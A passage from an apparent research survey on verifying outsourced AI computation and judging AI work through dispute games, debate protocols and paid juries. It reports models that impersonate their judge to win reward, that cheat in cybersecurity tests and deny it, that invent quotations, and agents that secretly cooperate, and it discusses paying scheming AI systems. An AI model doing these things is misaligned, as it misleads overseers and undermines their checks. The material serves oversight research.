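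TAO treats this kind of cheating as unprofitable because finding the right changes costs far more than the fee. That holds for a solver trying to save on computing, but not if someone outside the contract will pay 9,000 for a different answer. A larger deposit wouldn't help, because a result within the tolerance can't lose a dispute.

Results from other software can also be close to correct and still be wrong. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, audited 2,638 pieces of GPU code written by language models. All had passed a standard test, which compares their output with a reference on a few random inputs. Yet 39.5% had errors that no choice of tolerance would make acceptable, such as returning a finite number where the true result was infinite. TAO is less exposed to this problem because a challenger compares results on the buyer's actual input, but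 its thresholds come from only 50 samples per model.

### Checking a reply faster than generating it

A language model generates a reply one token at a time, and for each new token the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory again. A checker who already has the reply can process all its tokens in a single pass, which makes much better use of the GPU. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use this difference to design a protocol. They say a check takes about 1% of the resources needed for the original inference.

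The 1% figure comes from dividing the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and the reply. This formula doesn't describe the check, which has to process both. In the paper's own test, with a prompt of 512 tokens and a reply of 128, it would give 80%. The paper's measurements are more informative. A model with seven billion parameters took 1,278 milliseconds to generate the reply, and a checker took 33 milliseconds to process it, or 2.6%, though the paper's text puts the overhead at 0.78%. Several checkers can work at the same time, but each adds computation, so three would add about 8%.

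Cheaper checks greatly reduce the verifier's dilemma. In the inspection game with a reward of 440, cutting the cost of a check from 100 to 2.6 reduces the solver's cheating rate from 23% to 0.6%. The saving applies only to generated text, since each step of a training run depends on the one before and a checker can't skip ahead.

VeriLLM assigns a random committee to check each reply. Before seeing the solver's intermediate values, committee members commit to their own, and then reveal a random sample to show that they did the work. The comparison allows for rounding differences. When Wang and colleagues ran the same model on an Apple computer and an NVIDIA GPU, 1,240 of 3,584 values matched exactly, but only 29 did when the GPU ran a compressed version. This shows that the test can detect a compressed model, but they don't report an attack like TAO's, in which the solver tunes its changes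 to stay within the limits.

VeriLLM assumes that most checkers in the network are honest, but a small committee can still have a dishonest majority. If a third of all checkers are dishonest, 26% of random committees of three will have one. A solver can therefore respond to a rejection by asking for a second vote from a larger committee. If the committee accepts a false answer, the solver has no reason to ask for another vote, so Wang and colleagues rely on an honest checker to submit a cryptographic proof of the error.

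### Adding secure hardware

Someone chatting with a language model can't wait for a dispute window to close before getting a reply. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the model in the protected mode of NVIDIA's H100 GPU. The hardware signs a statement that links the prompt and the reply to a particular program. The buyer checks the signature in less than a second and accepts the reply provisionally. Outsiders can dispute it afterwards, and the solver has to produce a cryptographic proof for a random sample of up to 1% of replies.

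The buyer has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, at least until the dispute window closes. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected processors, and an attacker with the signing key could sign false statements. The disputes and random proofs are meant to guard against this, so the design also needs one honest challenger.

That challenger may not have the prompt it needs to rerun the computation. In this design, the buyer encrypts the prompt so that only the protected hardware can read it, and the solver publishes the reply and the signature but not the prompt. The buyer could reveal the prompt, but would lose the privacy that the encryption provided. Even with the prompt, a challenger would need to reproduce the reply exactly, so the rounding problem remains.

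The random proofs add a large cost even when they are rare. Chan and colleagues estimate that the protected mode causes a slowdown of about 15%. Their formula for the average cost also adds the cost of a proof multiplied by the probability that one is required. They describe proofs as costing more than 1,000 times as much as inference, so proving 1% of replies would add more than ten times the cost of inference. The design becomes affordable only if proofs are much rarer or much cheaper. Chan and colleagues estimate an extra seven cents per query, but their results come from simulations.

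### The falling cost of proofs

In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing a cryptographic proof took at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Proving one pass through a network of 125 million parameters took more than a minute, and proving one training step took about 15 minutes.

For inference, this figure is out of date. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider prove that a particular model produced a reply. The provider first commits to the model's parameters. This takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment covers about 16 million requests. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports that producing the proofs takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, which has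 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, and it is fastest when it proves 24 requests together, which takes almost four minutes. Attestable, a company that launched in August 2026, reports practical proofs with a limit of 16,000 tokens. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the company's benchmarks are early results from a single GPU. The proofs that Solberg describes in *Sable* (2026) take 41 to 50 times the computing time of ordinary inference. This is a lower overhead than FlashProve's, but for a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters.

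For a reply that costs 100 to generate, the methods compare roughly as follows, leaving out blockchain fees and the cost of any disputes:

| Method | Total cost | What the buyer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Verde with RepOps, Llama-8B | 396 | One honest provider |
| TAO, with one full rerun | 200 | A challenger who disputes every wrong answer, and a mostly honest committee |
| VeriLLM, with three checkers | 108 | An honest majority of all checkers |
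| Secure hardware, without random proofs | 115 | The chip's maker, with challengers as a backup |
| Solberg's *Sable* | 4,200 to 5,100 | The cryptography and the proving software |
| FlashProve | 7,100 to 9,600 | The cryptography and the proving software |

Disputes are still much cheaper than proofs, but proofs can keep a model's parameters secret. A FlashProve proof reveals nothing about the parameters, whereas a challenger needs a copy of the model to rerun it. TAO therefore covers only open models and settings where authorised checkers have access to the model.

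Proofs of fine-tuning, however, still take around 1,000 times as much computation as the fine-tuning itself. At that ratio, proving a training job that costs 10,000 would cost ten million. With Verde, the total would be about 33,400 at the overhead measured for Llama-1B, provided that the job fits on one GPU. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical means of verifying frontier training exists yet, but argue that cryptographic proofs could provide one.

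### Paid work so far

Gensyn has come closest to using these methods commercially. Its evaluation service, Judge, uses RepOps and Verde to score the output of AI models, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026). The company opened its main network on 22 April 2026 with Delphi, a platform where people trade on the outcomes of events. Gensyn (2026) says that "verifiable AI models" decide those outcomes. Bettors can profit from a wrong answer, so Delphi has the problem of outside benefits, which makes deposits hard to set.

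Paid training is further off. Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* reports more than 230,000 training runs on Gensyn's public test network, but lists auditable training among the products the company still planned to build in the third quarter of 2026. TAO's contracts ran on an Ethereum test network, and Wang and colleagues tested VeriLLM on a ten-node prototype.

Governments may eventually want computation verified too, since a treaty limiting AI training would require checking what data centres are running. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready. A pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Dispute protocols would also need adapting, because they check whether a declared program ran correctly, while an inspector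 would want to know whether the same machines were running anything else.

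## Disputes over work that has no agreed program

An honest party wins at bisection because both sides have agreed on a program, which fixes the right answer. A research report, a design or a code review has no such program. Two competent people would do the job differently, so a difference between their results doesn't show that either of them cheated, and the referee has no step to repeat. Researchers have tried settling such disputes with a measurement, a human judgement on one small point, or a jury's vote.

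### Choosing between two models

*Refereed Learning* is about a client who must choose the more accurate of two models without knowing how they were built. In its main example, the models predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction means making the proteins, purifying them and imaging them with an electron microscope, so the client wants to do this as rarely as possible. Two rival provers, with more computing power or better access to data than the client, help it choose. At least one must be honest.

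In the simplest protocol, the client picks proteins at random and asks both provers for each model's prediction and the true result. If the provers disagree about any value, the client checks one such value itself and then relies on the prover that got it right, so it never makes more than one measurement. Ignoring constant factors, comparing the models to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 proteins. If the client also accepts up to 10% more error than the better model makes, the provers need to measure only about 100 of them.

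Random samples are of little use when both models are very accurate. If the models differ on one input in a billion, 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss every difference. A second protocol therefore samples only from the inputs where the models disagree. The client can't find these inputs itself, so it asks the provers to count them and settles any dispute about the count by repeated halving.

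Suppose there are eight inputs and the models disagree on inputs 2 and 7, but a dishonest prover claims three disagreements. It has to say how many are in each half, with the counts adding up to three, and it claims two in the first half and one in the second. The honest prover objects to the first half, which contains only one. The dishonest prover then claims one disagreement among inputs 1 and 2 and another among inputs 3 and 4. The honest prover objects to the second pair, and the dishonest prover has to name an input, say input 3. The client runs both models on it and finds that they agree.

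For inputs of *d* bits and any ε > 0, the client ends up with a model that satisfies

error of chosen model ≤ (1 + ε) × error of better model,

except with a small probability that it can set in advance. It makes one measurement of the truth and exchanges (1 + 1/ε²) × poly(*d*) bits with the provers, where poly(*d*) is some fixed power of *d*. If some errors are worse than others, the factor rises to 3 + ε, so a client who could have had an average error of 1% may get slightly more than 3%.

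The provers do most of the computation. To count the 100-bit inputs on which the models disagree, an honest prover with no special knowledge of the models would have to examine about 10³⁰ inputs. *Refereed Learning* proves that, under standard assumptions about hard problems, no general protocol with a purely relative guarantee can avoid exponential work. The honest prover is guaranteed to win only if it can feasibly do the count, for example because each model depends on just a few known bits of the input. The sampling protocol is feasible to run, but it gives model builders no reason to reduce errors that the sample is too small to detect.

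Both protocols need a true answer that the client can measure. A protein model has one, but most research reports don't.

### Judging one point in an argument

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about an answer in short statements while a human judge decides which system was more truthful and useful. In a code review, the challenger might say that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The solver traces the function and cites a library's documentation, and the challenger replies that the live system uses a different version of the library. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

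In an early test by Irving and colleagues, two agents debated to convince a weak image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. They also showed that, with perfect play, a debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if they take a very long time.

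Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read only log₂ *s* + 3 bits of such a debate's transcript when the function in dispute is computed by a circuit of *s* logic gates. For a trillion gates, that is about 43 bits. But the original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and a real honest debater might be unable to carry out its winning strategy.

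*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which a solver writes out its whole argument in steps that a human could check. A challenger names one step, and the judge rules only on that step. An honest debater does little more work than solving the problem takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

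Because people's judgements vary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version for uncertain judgements. Suppose the solver is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes a study and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in its method. If the challenger objects, the judge asks human raters, and the solver wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

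This version requires that small changes in human judgement have a limited effect on the final answer. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" may change by at most *K*δ. The judge then reaches the right verdict at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. The number of ratings grows with *K*². For a fixed *K* it is constant in theory, but the published protocol uses about 20 million ratings of the disputed step even when *K* is 1. (A version that the researchers checked in Lean has different constants.) A practical system would have to accept much rougher estimates.

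The solver must also write the full argument in a form that humans can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that this form can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when a version that another AI system could check is short. The solver could expand only the parts that the challenger disputes, but a dishonest solver could then hide errors in the parts left unexpanded.

### Flaws that nobody can find

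In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described a weakness now called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest solver breaks a false claim into parts so that both sides know one part must be wrong but neither can tell which.

Suppose the solver claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large secret primes. The challenger runs a fast test and learns that the number isn't prime. But the solver divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The challenger would have to factor the number to pick the right range. No known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, so the challenger loses despite knowing that the claim is false.

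Bisection avoids this problem because the challenger can recompute every state. A challenger who can only guess would find the false point once in a million debates if each claim splits into 100 parts and the debate goes three levels deep. Deterring a solver from cheating on the job that costs 100 would then take a deposit of about 100 million.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the challenger express its uncertainty instead of finding the flaw:

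1. The solver breaks its claim into *q* smaller claims.
2. The challenger estimates how likely the smaller claims are to be true.
3. The solver picks one whose estimate it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this on the chosen claim. The solver scores points when the challenger's new estimates contradict its old ones in the predicted direction, and loses points when they contradict them in the other direction. The points at stake grow each round.
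5. After the last round, a human judges one small claim, and the protocol compares that judgement with the challenger's final estimate.

If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, the challenger estimates that each has a 10% chance of being false. The solver can't find an estimate that is badly wrong, so it gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

An honest solver can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is the stability limit. Over *d* levels, an honest solver that can answer all the smaller claims has an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1). A dishonest solver scores less on average against a suitable challenger, whether or not its argument is stable.

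That challenger may be hard to obtain. The limit on its size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 512 for three smaller claims and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it exists, but their method of constructing it needs the true answers, so in practice training would have to find it. (Their first version had an error in the definition of stability, which they corrected in July 2026.)

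The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. That may be enough for training a model, but a contract that confiscates a deposit needs a reliable verdict on each disputed job.

### Sampling claims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol whose guarantee holds for each question. The challenger either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors or picks a smaller claim at random for the next level, and it doesn't estimate anything in either case.

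Suppose a research report relies on an assumption that, according to the solver, 66 of 99 published papers support. If most of the papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the solver's 66 entries are false. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has a 26% chance of finding a false one. If the solver had claimed exactly 50, a single false entry could change the result, and a random pick might find it only 2% of the time. The protocol therefore makes a solver who relies on such a narrow margin lose immediately.

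For other kinds of argument, the challenger gives each smaller claim a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is called the fractional block sensitivity. The challenger picks each claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by this sum. Here each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. If every level has a sensitivity of at most ρ, a false answer loses with probability at least

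1/ρ^*d*.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, the detection rate per debate is 1 in 64. About 293 debates would catch a false answer 99% of the time, whereas an exhaustive check could involve checking 99³ (970,299) small claims. A buyer could also hold one debate per job and rely on the deposit. For the job that costs 100, a deposit of 6,280 would deter cheating at that rate, provided the solver has no outside reason to cheat.

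An honest solver always wins if it can answer the smaller claims and find a stable argument. An honest challenger needs to understand the argument's structure but doesn't need to know which claim is false. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask humans for their judgements, without seeing how those judgements are made. According to Li and colleagues, the single-prover protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) work if the conclusion still holds when a small share of the human judgements are wrong.

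The proof assumes the judge decides the last small claim correctly. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 2% of true claims. After a single debate, an honest solver with 6,280 at stake would lose its deposit and fee 2% of the time, an average loss of 128 on a job that earns it a profit of 20. If the buyer repeated the debate 293 times and punished any loss, an honest solver would be punished 99.7% of the time, assuming the judge's errors were independent. The buyer would instead have to compare the number of losses with the number expected from an honest solver, which takes many more debates.

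Some true arguments also lose. For example, a proof that needs all 1,000 of its steps has a sensitivity of 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that solvers could have mathematical claims checked in Lean and reserve debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### How well judges do

The theory leaves open whether real judges side with the honest debater. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), with 507 people and debates about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words. Each person chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

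Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one statement, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Debate therefore helped people who had started with false beliefs. But if money had depended on these verdicts, the honest side would still have lost 42% of the time. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

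Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which may explain some of this variation.

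In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model instead of only testing it. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions. In one version the judge received only the solution. In the other it also received a critique written by the model being trained, and that model received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge never received the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

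Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words or fewer because, without a limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques that impressed the judge. With a weaker judge, it also learned to invent quotations from the solution. In a separate test, they trained the critic with the correct answers. It learned to recognise wrong solutions but improved slowly at convincing the judge of the truth. An honest party can therefore know the answer and still lose, whereas in bisection the referee would settle the dispute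 by doing the calculation itself.

These tests used questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but false arguments to be harder for an AI judge to reject where no objective answer exists. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that debaters can follow the rules and argue honestly while using the transcript to pass on information that nobody wanted disclosed, which a correct verdict wouldn't prevent.

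### Juries paid for agreement

A buyer can also ask a jury to decide the whole question. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) describes such a system for the Solana blockchain. The system pays jurors who vote for the final ruling and fines those who vote against it. It judges jurors by their agreement with each other because nobody knows the true answer for certain.

In Schuh's example, a contract holds 2,000 USDC, a token worth about a dollar each, for a freelance developer. The client says the developer didn't deliver the work. The dispute proceeds as follows:

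1. The filing costs 20 USDC, of which 15 is for three jurors and 5 is a reserve for rewarding a successful appeal.
2. The system draws the jurors at random, with a better chance for those who have deposited more. Each has a deposit of at least 1,000 units.
3. The jurors examine the evidence, commit to their votes by hash and reveal them later.
4. Two jurors vote for a refund and one votes to pay the developer.
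5. Nobody appeals within 72 hours. The two jurors in the majority receive 7 USDC each and share the 200 units that the third juror forfeits.
6. The client gets the 2,000 USDC back. The dispute has cost 15 USDC plus transaction fees and taken about four days.

A juror earns the most by voting for the ruling it expects. This produces correct rulings if jurors expect one another to examine the evidence and usually get it right. But fines go to other jurors, so three jurors who all make the same mistake, or all vote for a refund without reading anything, still earn 5 USDC each if nobody appeals. Planted errors could test jurors only on questions the system already had answers to.

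Either side can appeal to a larger jury, first of seven members, then 15 and finally 31. All jurors, including those from earlier rounds, win or lose money according to the final ruling. If each juror is right 55% of the time and their errors are independent, a jury of three is right 57% of the time and a jury of 31 is right 71% of the time. If jurors are usually wrong, a larger jury is less accurate. With the 41.3% accuracy that Carro and colleagues measured before the debates, 31 independent jurors would be right about 16% of the time. At the 57.6% measured afterwards, they would be right about 80% of the time, so it may help to let jurors read a debate before they vote. However, jurors who share a misconception don't make independent errors, so adding more of them doesn't help much.

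### What a jury can protect

Schuh advises against using a jury for disputes worth more than its security ceiling,

*C*\* = min(*C*(stake), *C*(bribe)).

*C*(stake) is the cost of acquiring a majority of the jurors' deposits, and *C*(bribe) is the cost of bribing enough jurors. A bribe has to cover at least the fee *f* that a juror gives up and the fine λ that it risks, which is 5 + 200 = 205 in the example. An attacker needs two of the first three jurors and a majority of every larger jury the dispute reaches:

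| Appeals by the losing side | Jurors bribed in total | Cost of the bribes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 410 |
| 1 | 6 | 1,230 |
| 2 | 14 | 2,870 |
| 3 | 30 | 6,150 |

Stealing the 2,000 USDC is profitable unless the victim appeals twice. The two appeals require 75 and 155 USDC, nearly half of which is a bond returned at the end. If 100 jurors have each deposited 1,000 units worth a dollar apiece, half of the deposits would cost $50,000. Bribery costs less, so the ceiling is $6,150, but only if the victim keeps appealing. Schuh notes that the attacker could also pay the victim not to appeal.

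The ceiling may be lower still. An attacker can promise to compensate only jurors who vote its way and lose. If enough jurors believe the promise, they vote its way and win, so the attacker pays nothing. Hiding the votes doesn't prevent bribery, because a juror can prove how it voted by revealing the number it used in its hash. Schuh relies on appeals as a defence and expects the jurors' token to lose its value after an attack. But the deposits can also be in USDC, which would keep its value, so an attacker could put up most of the deposits, win the dispute and withdraw its money.

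Jurors are drawn at random, so an attacker who buys a majority of the deposits can still lose some verdicts. An attacker with 40% of the deposits controls 35% of three-member juries but only 13% of 31-member juries. With 60%, the attacker controls 65% of three-member juries and 87% of 31-member juries, so appeals to larger juries help the attacker.

Schuh tested Accord with calculations and simulations, not live disputes. Kleros, the Ethereum system on which he based it, has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. Voting systems without randomly drawn juries have had problems. In March 2025, for example, someone with about 25% of the votes in UMA, which settles questions for other contracts, changed the outcome of a $7 million bet on Polymarket.

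### Matching the method to the work

| Method | What the referee decides | Main cost | What the honest side needs in order to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refereed learning | One measurement or model output | The provers' sampling or counting | Enough resources to measure or count |
| Doubly-efficient debate | One step of a written argument | Writing every step in a form humans can check | Reliable judgement of that step |
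| Prover-estimator debate | One small claim | Training a capable challenger | A stable argument, and many cases to average over |
| Li and colleagues' debate | One small claim | About ρ^*d* debates for reliable detection | A stable argument and an accurate judge |
| Accord | The whole question | 15 USDC for three jurors, more with appeals | A jury that is mostly honest and usually right |

A buyer may need several of these methods for a single job. A research report might include a statistical analysis, a forecasting model and a literature review. If the solver submits the analysis as a program with its data, bisection can settle whether the program produced the reported numbers. Refereed learning can compare the forecasting model with a rival if the buyer can observe some of the outcomes. Debate suits the literature review, where the conclusion rests on many papers and the judge can read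 one of them.

Disputes over whether the analysis was a sensible choice, or whether the report answers the buyer's question, are harder to reduce to a single point. A jury can decide them, but like TAO's committee, it can outvote an honest party that is right. The buyer can prevent some of these disputes by stating in advance what the report must contain and what evidence would count against it.

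## Using a dispute game to pay an AI system with unknown motives

Suppose a developer has a useful AI system but doesn't know what the system is trying to achieve. The developer could offer the system a contract. The system does a job and commits to its result, and other AI systems or people may dispute the result within a fixed period. The developer referees any dispute and pays the system only if no dispute succeeds.

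Asking the system about its conduct is a poor substitute. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a set of British cybersecurity tests cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. A contract that pays for surviving output doesn't depend on a confession, but it makes other assumptions:

| Role | Who or what fills it | What has to be true |
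|---|---|---|
| Solver | The AI system with unknown motives | It wants the pay |
| Challenger | Other models, ordinary software or people | It finds and reports false results often enough |
| Referee | A computer the developer controls | The solver can't influence it |
| Deposit | Pay the developer holds back | The solver would rather keep it than cheat |

### Proposals for paying AI systems

*Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 Redwood Research essay by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, considers AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals but are too weak to have much chance of taking control. A developer could pay such a system to stop sabotaging its work, reveal its true aims or point out security flaws. Since AI systems aren't legal persons, the money would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. Most of it would stay in escrow,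 possibly for years, until people had better tools for judging from stored records whether the system had kept its promises. Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, published a week later, also makes payment depend on checking how the system would spend the money.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sorts what an AI system could sell by how soon the buyer can check it. A system can immediately show evidence of its own misalignment, but the quality of its alignment research may take months or years to judge. A promise not to seize power is also hard to verify. The paper recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete soon.

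Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to prefer small, likely payments to large, unlikely gains, so that modest wages would keep them cooperative. For work that is hard to evaluate, it suggests paying later, auditing random parts in depth, or having an AI with different weights criticise the work in a debate.

Redwood Research doesn't mention verification games. The taxonomy's discussion of compliance relies on later verification and better oversight, not on disputes. Forethought comes closest because it discusses debate, which is a kind of dispute game, but its worked example for hard-to-evaluate tasks is about delayed pay. Using bisection, withheld pay and paid challengers in such a deal would therefore extend these proposals. It would mainly help with their timing problem, because a dispute over a replayable job can end within days, so the system wouldn't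 have to trust people to pay it years later.

### When several checkers count as one

The dispute protocol needs at least one honest, competent challenger. A developer can cheaply run a hundred copies of a model as challengers, but they may all miss the same errors.

Several recent papers measure how often models make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the relationship between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

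*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ)

independent votes. For the nine models φ was 0.39, which gives 2.18 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6.

*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the formula to 21 judges that checked product descriptions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that even two models that differed only in the random seed used to train them were not near-perfect duplicates, with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three leading models made forecasts, and their errors were far more alike than those of human forecasters, whose correlations are typically 0.1 to 0.3. (The formula supplies the 0.21 and the 1.2 below.)

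| Source | Models | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 judges | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 forecasters | 0.77 | 1.2 |

These figures count against juries more than against bisection, where one correct challenger can defeat any number of wrong ones. Kohli's majority was right on 72% of items, while at least one of the nine models was right on 95%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Luck may explain part of the 98.4%, since at least one of 15 people guessing at random on a four-option question would be right 98.7% of the time. A challenger also has to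 know that it's right before it risks a dispute.

For a dispute game, the important number is the chance that every checker misses the same error. If two checkers each miss a fraction *m* of errors, and their misses have a correlation of φ, both miss

*m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*).

If each checker misses 10% of errors (*m* = 10%), 1% of errors would get past both of two independent checkers. At SynthAVE's correlations, 4.1% would get past two models from different families and 5.8% would get past two from the same family. Two checkers that always miss the same errors would miss 10%, as many as one checker alone.

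The evidence is mixed on whether better models will make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors. But in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

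*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's strongest model, so the second model may have helped because it was more capable, not because it was different.

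Some AI verifiers barely check the work. In *TeamBench* (2026), where one agent does a task and another verifies it, verifiers that gave a verdict accepted faulty work 49.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the many cases with no verdict were included. Some verifiers simply repeated the worker's claim to have finished.

A replayable job avoids many of these problems because the checker reruns a program instead of judging the result. The checker doesn't need to be an AI system. An ordinary script, which has no aims of its own, can rerun the job and compare hashes. The developer still has to make sure the solver can't edit the script.

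An AI checker may share the solver's aims as well as its errors. The counter-collusion contracts of Dong and colleagues reward a worker for betraying its partner, but they assume that each worker cares only about its own profit. Two copies of one model might both prefer a particular wrong answer to the reward. A developer also can't assume that its agents will work separately, because *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes agents from one company secretly working together. Checkers from another developer, older models with a good record, and people are all less likely to share the solver's aims, but any of them still might.

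### Pay in place of a deposit

An AI system may own nothing that it could deposit. The developer can still withhold its pay, which the system loses if a challenger proves the result false. With no deposit and no outside benefit, the honesty condition becomes

*p* ≥ *k*/*R*,

where *k* is what the system saves by not doing the work and *R* is the fee. For the job that costs 100, a fee of 120 requires a detection rate of 83%, while a fee of 1,000 requires 10%. If the developer relied on reviewers as good as Song's, and the solver's errors were as easy to find as the planted ones, the fee would have to be at least 234 with two reviews by the same model, or 176 with the mixed pair.

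The developer can avoid very high fees by withholding the pay for several jobs and confiscating all of it after one proven fraud. At 120 per job, deterring fraud requires an 83% chance of detection on the first job, 42% on the second and 21% on the fourth. By the ninth, the system has 960 in withheld pay plus the current fee at stake, so a 9.3% chance is enough. The developer can therefore check nearly everything at first and less later.

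A system with no money also can't buy computing time and wait for reimbursement. If the developer supplies machine time worth 100 in advance and withholds only the remaining 20 of the fee, a system that diverts the machine time to another purpose gains 100 and risks 20. No detection rate can deter it on a single job. The developer can meter the machines to make diversion harder, or put more of the reward at risk.

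All of this works only if the system expects to receive its pay. If it thinks the developer will honour the contract with probability *c*, the condition with a deposit or withheld pay *D* and an outside benefit *B* is

*p* ≥ (*B* + *k*) / (*c*(*R* + *D*) + *B*).

With a fee of 1,000, no deposit and no outside benefit, a system that puts *c* at 50% needs to face a 20% chance of detection instead of 10%. Redwood Research sees the difficulty of making believable promises as the central obstacle to deals. Developers control most of what a model is told, and could have trained it to believe in a payment that doesn't exist.

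The taxonomy suggests payouts that the system can verify and the developer can't take back. These build trust, but the developer can't use their loss to penalize cheating. If the developer pays 200 of the 1,000 at the start, only 800 remains at stake, and the required detection rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. That small increase is worth accepting if the advance makes the system more confident that it will be paid the rest.

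Legal rights could also make the promise more credible. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a disagreement over whether AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, as companies can. Some supporters of deals think these rights would help with enforcement but aren't strictly necessary. *Agenda*, a plan for trading with partly misaligned AI systems, notes that the infrastructure for such deals doesn't exist yet.

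### When the model wants a wrong answer to stand

For an AI system, the saving *k* from cheating may be close to zero, because the system doesn't get tired and may have no other use for the computing time. A system that is motivated only by the fee and saves nothing by cheating would be honest at any detection rate above zero. The danger comes from *B*, the value a system places on a wrong answer for reasons outside the contract.

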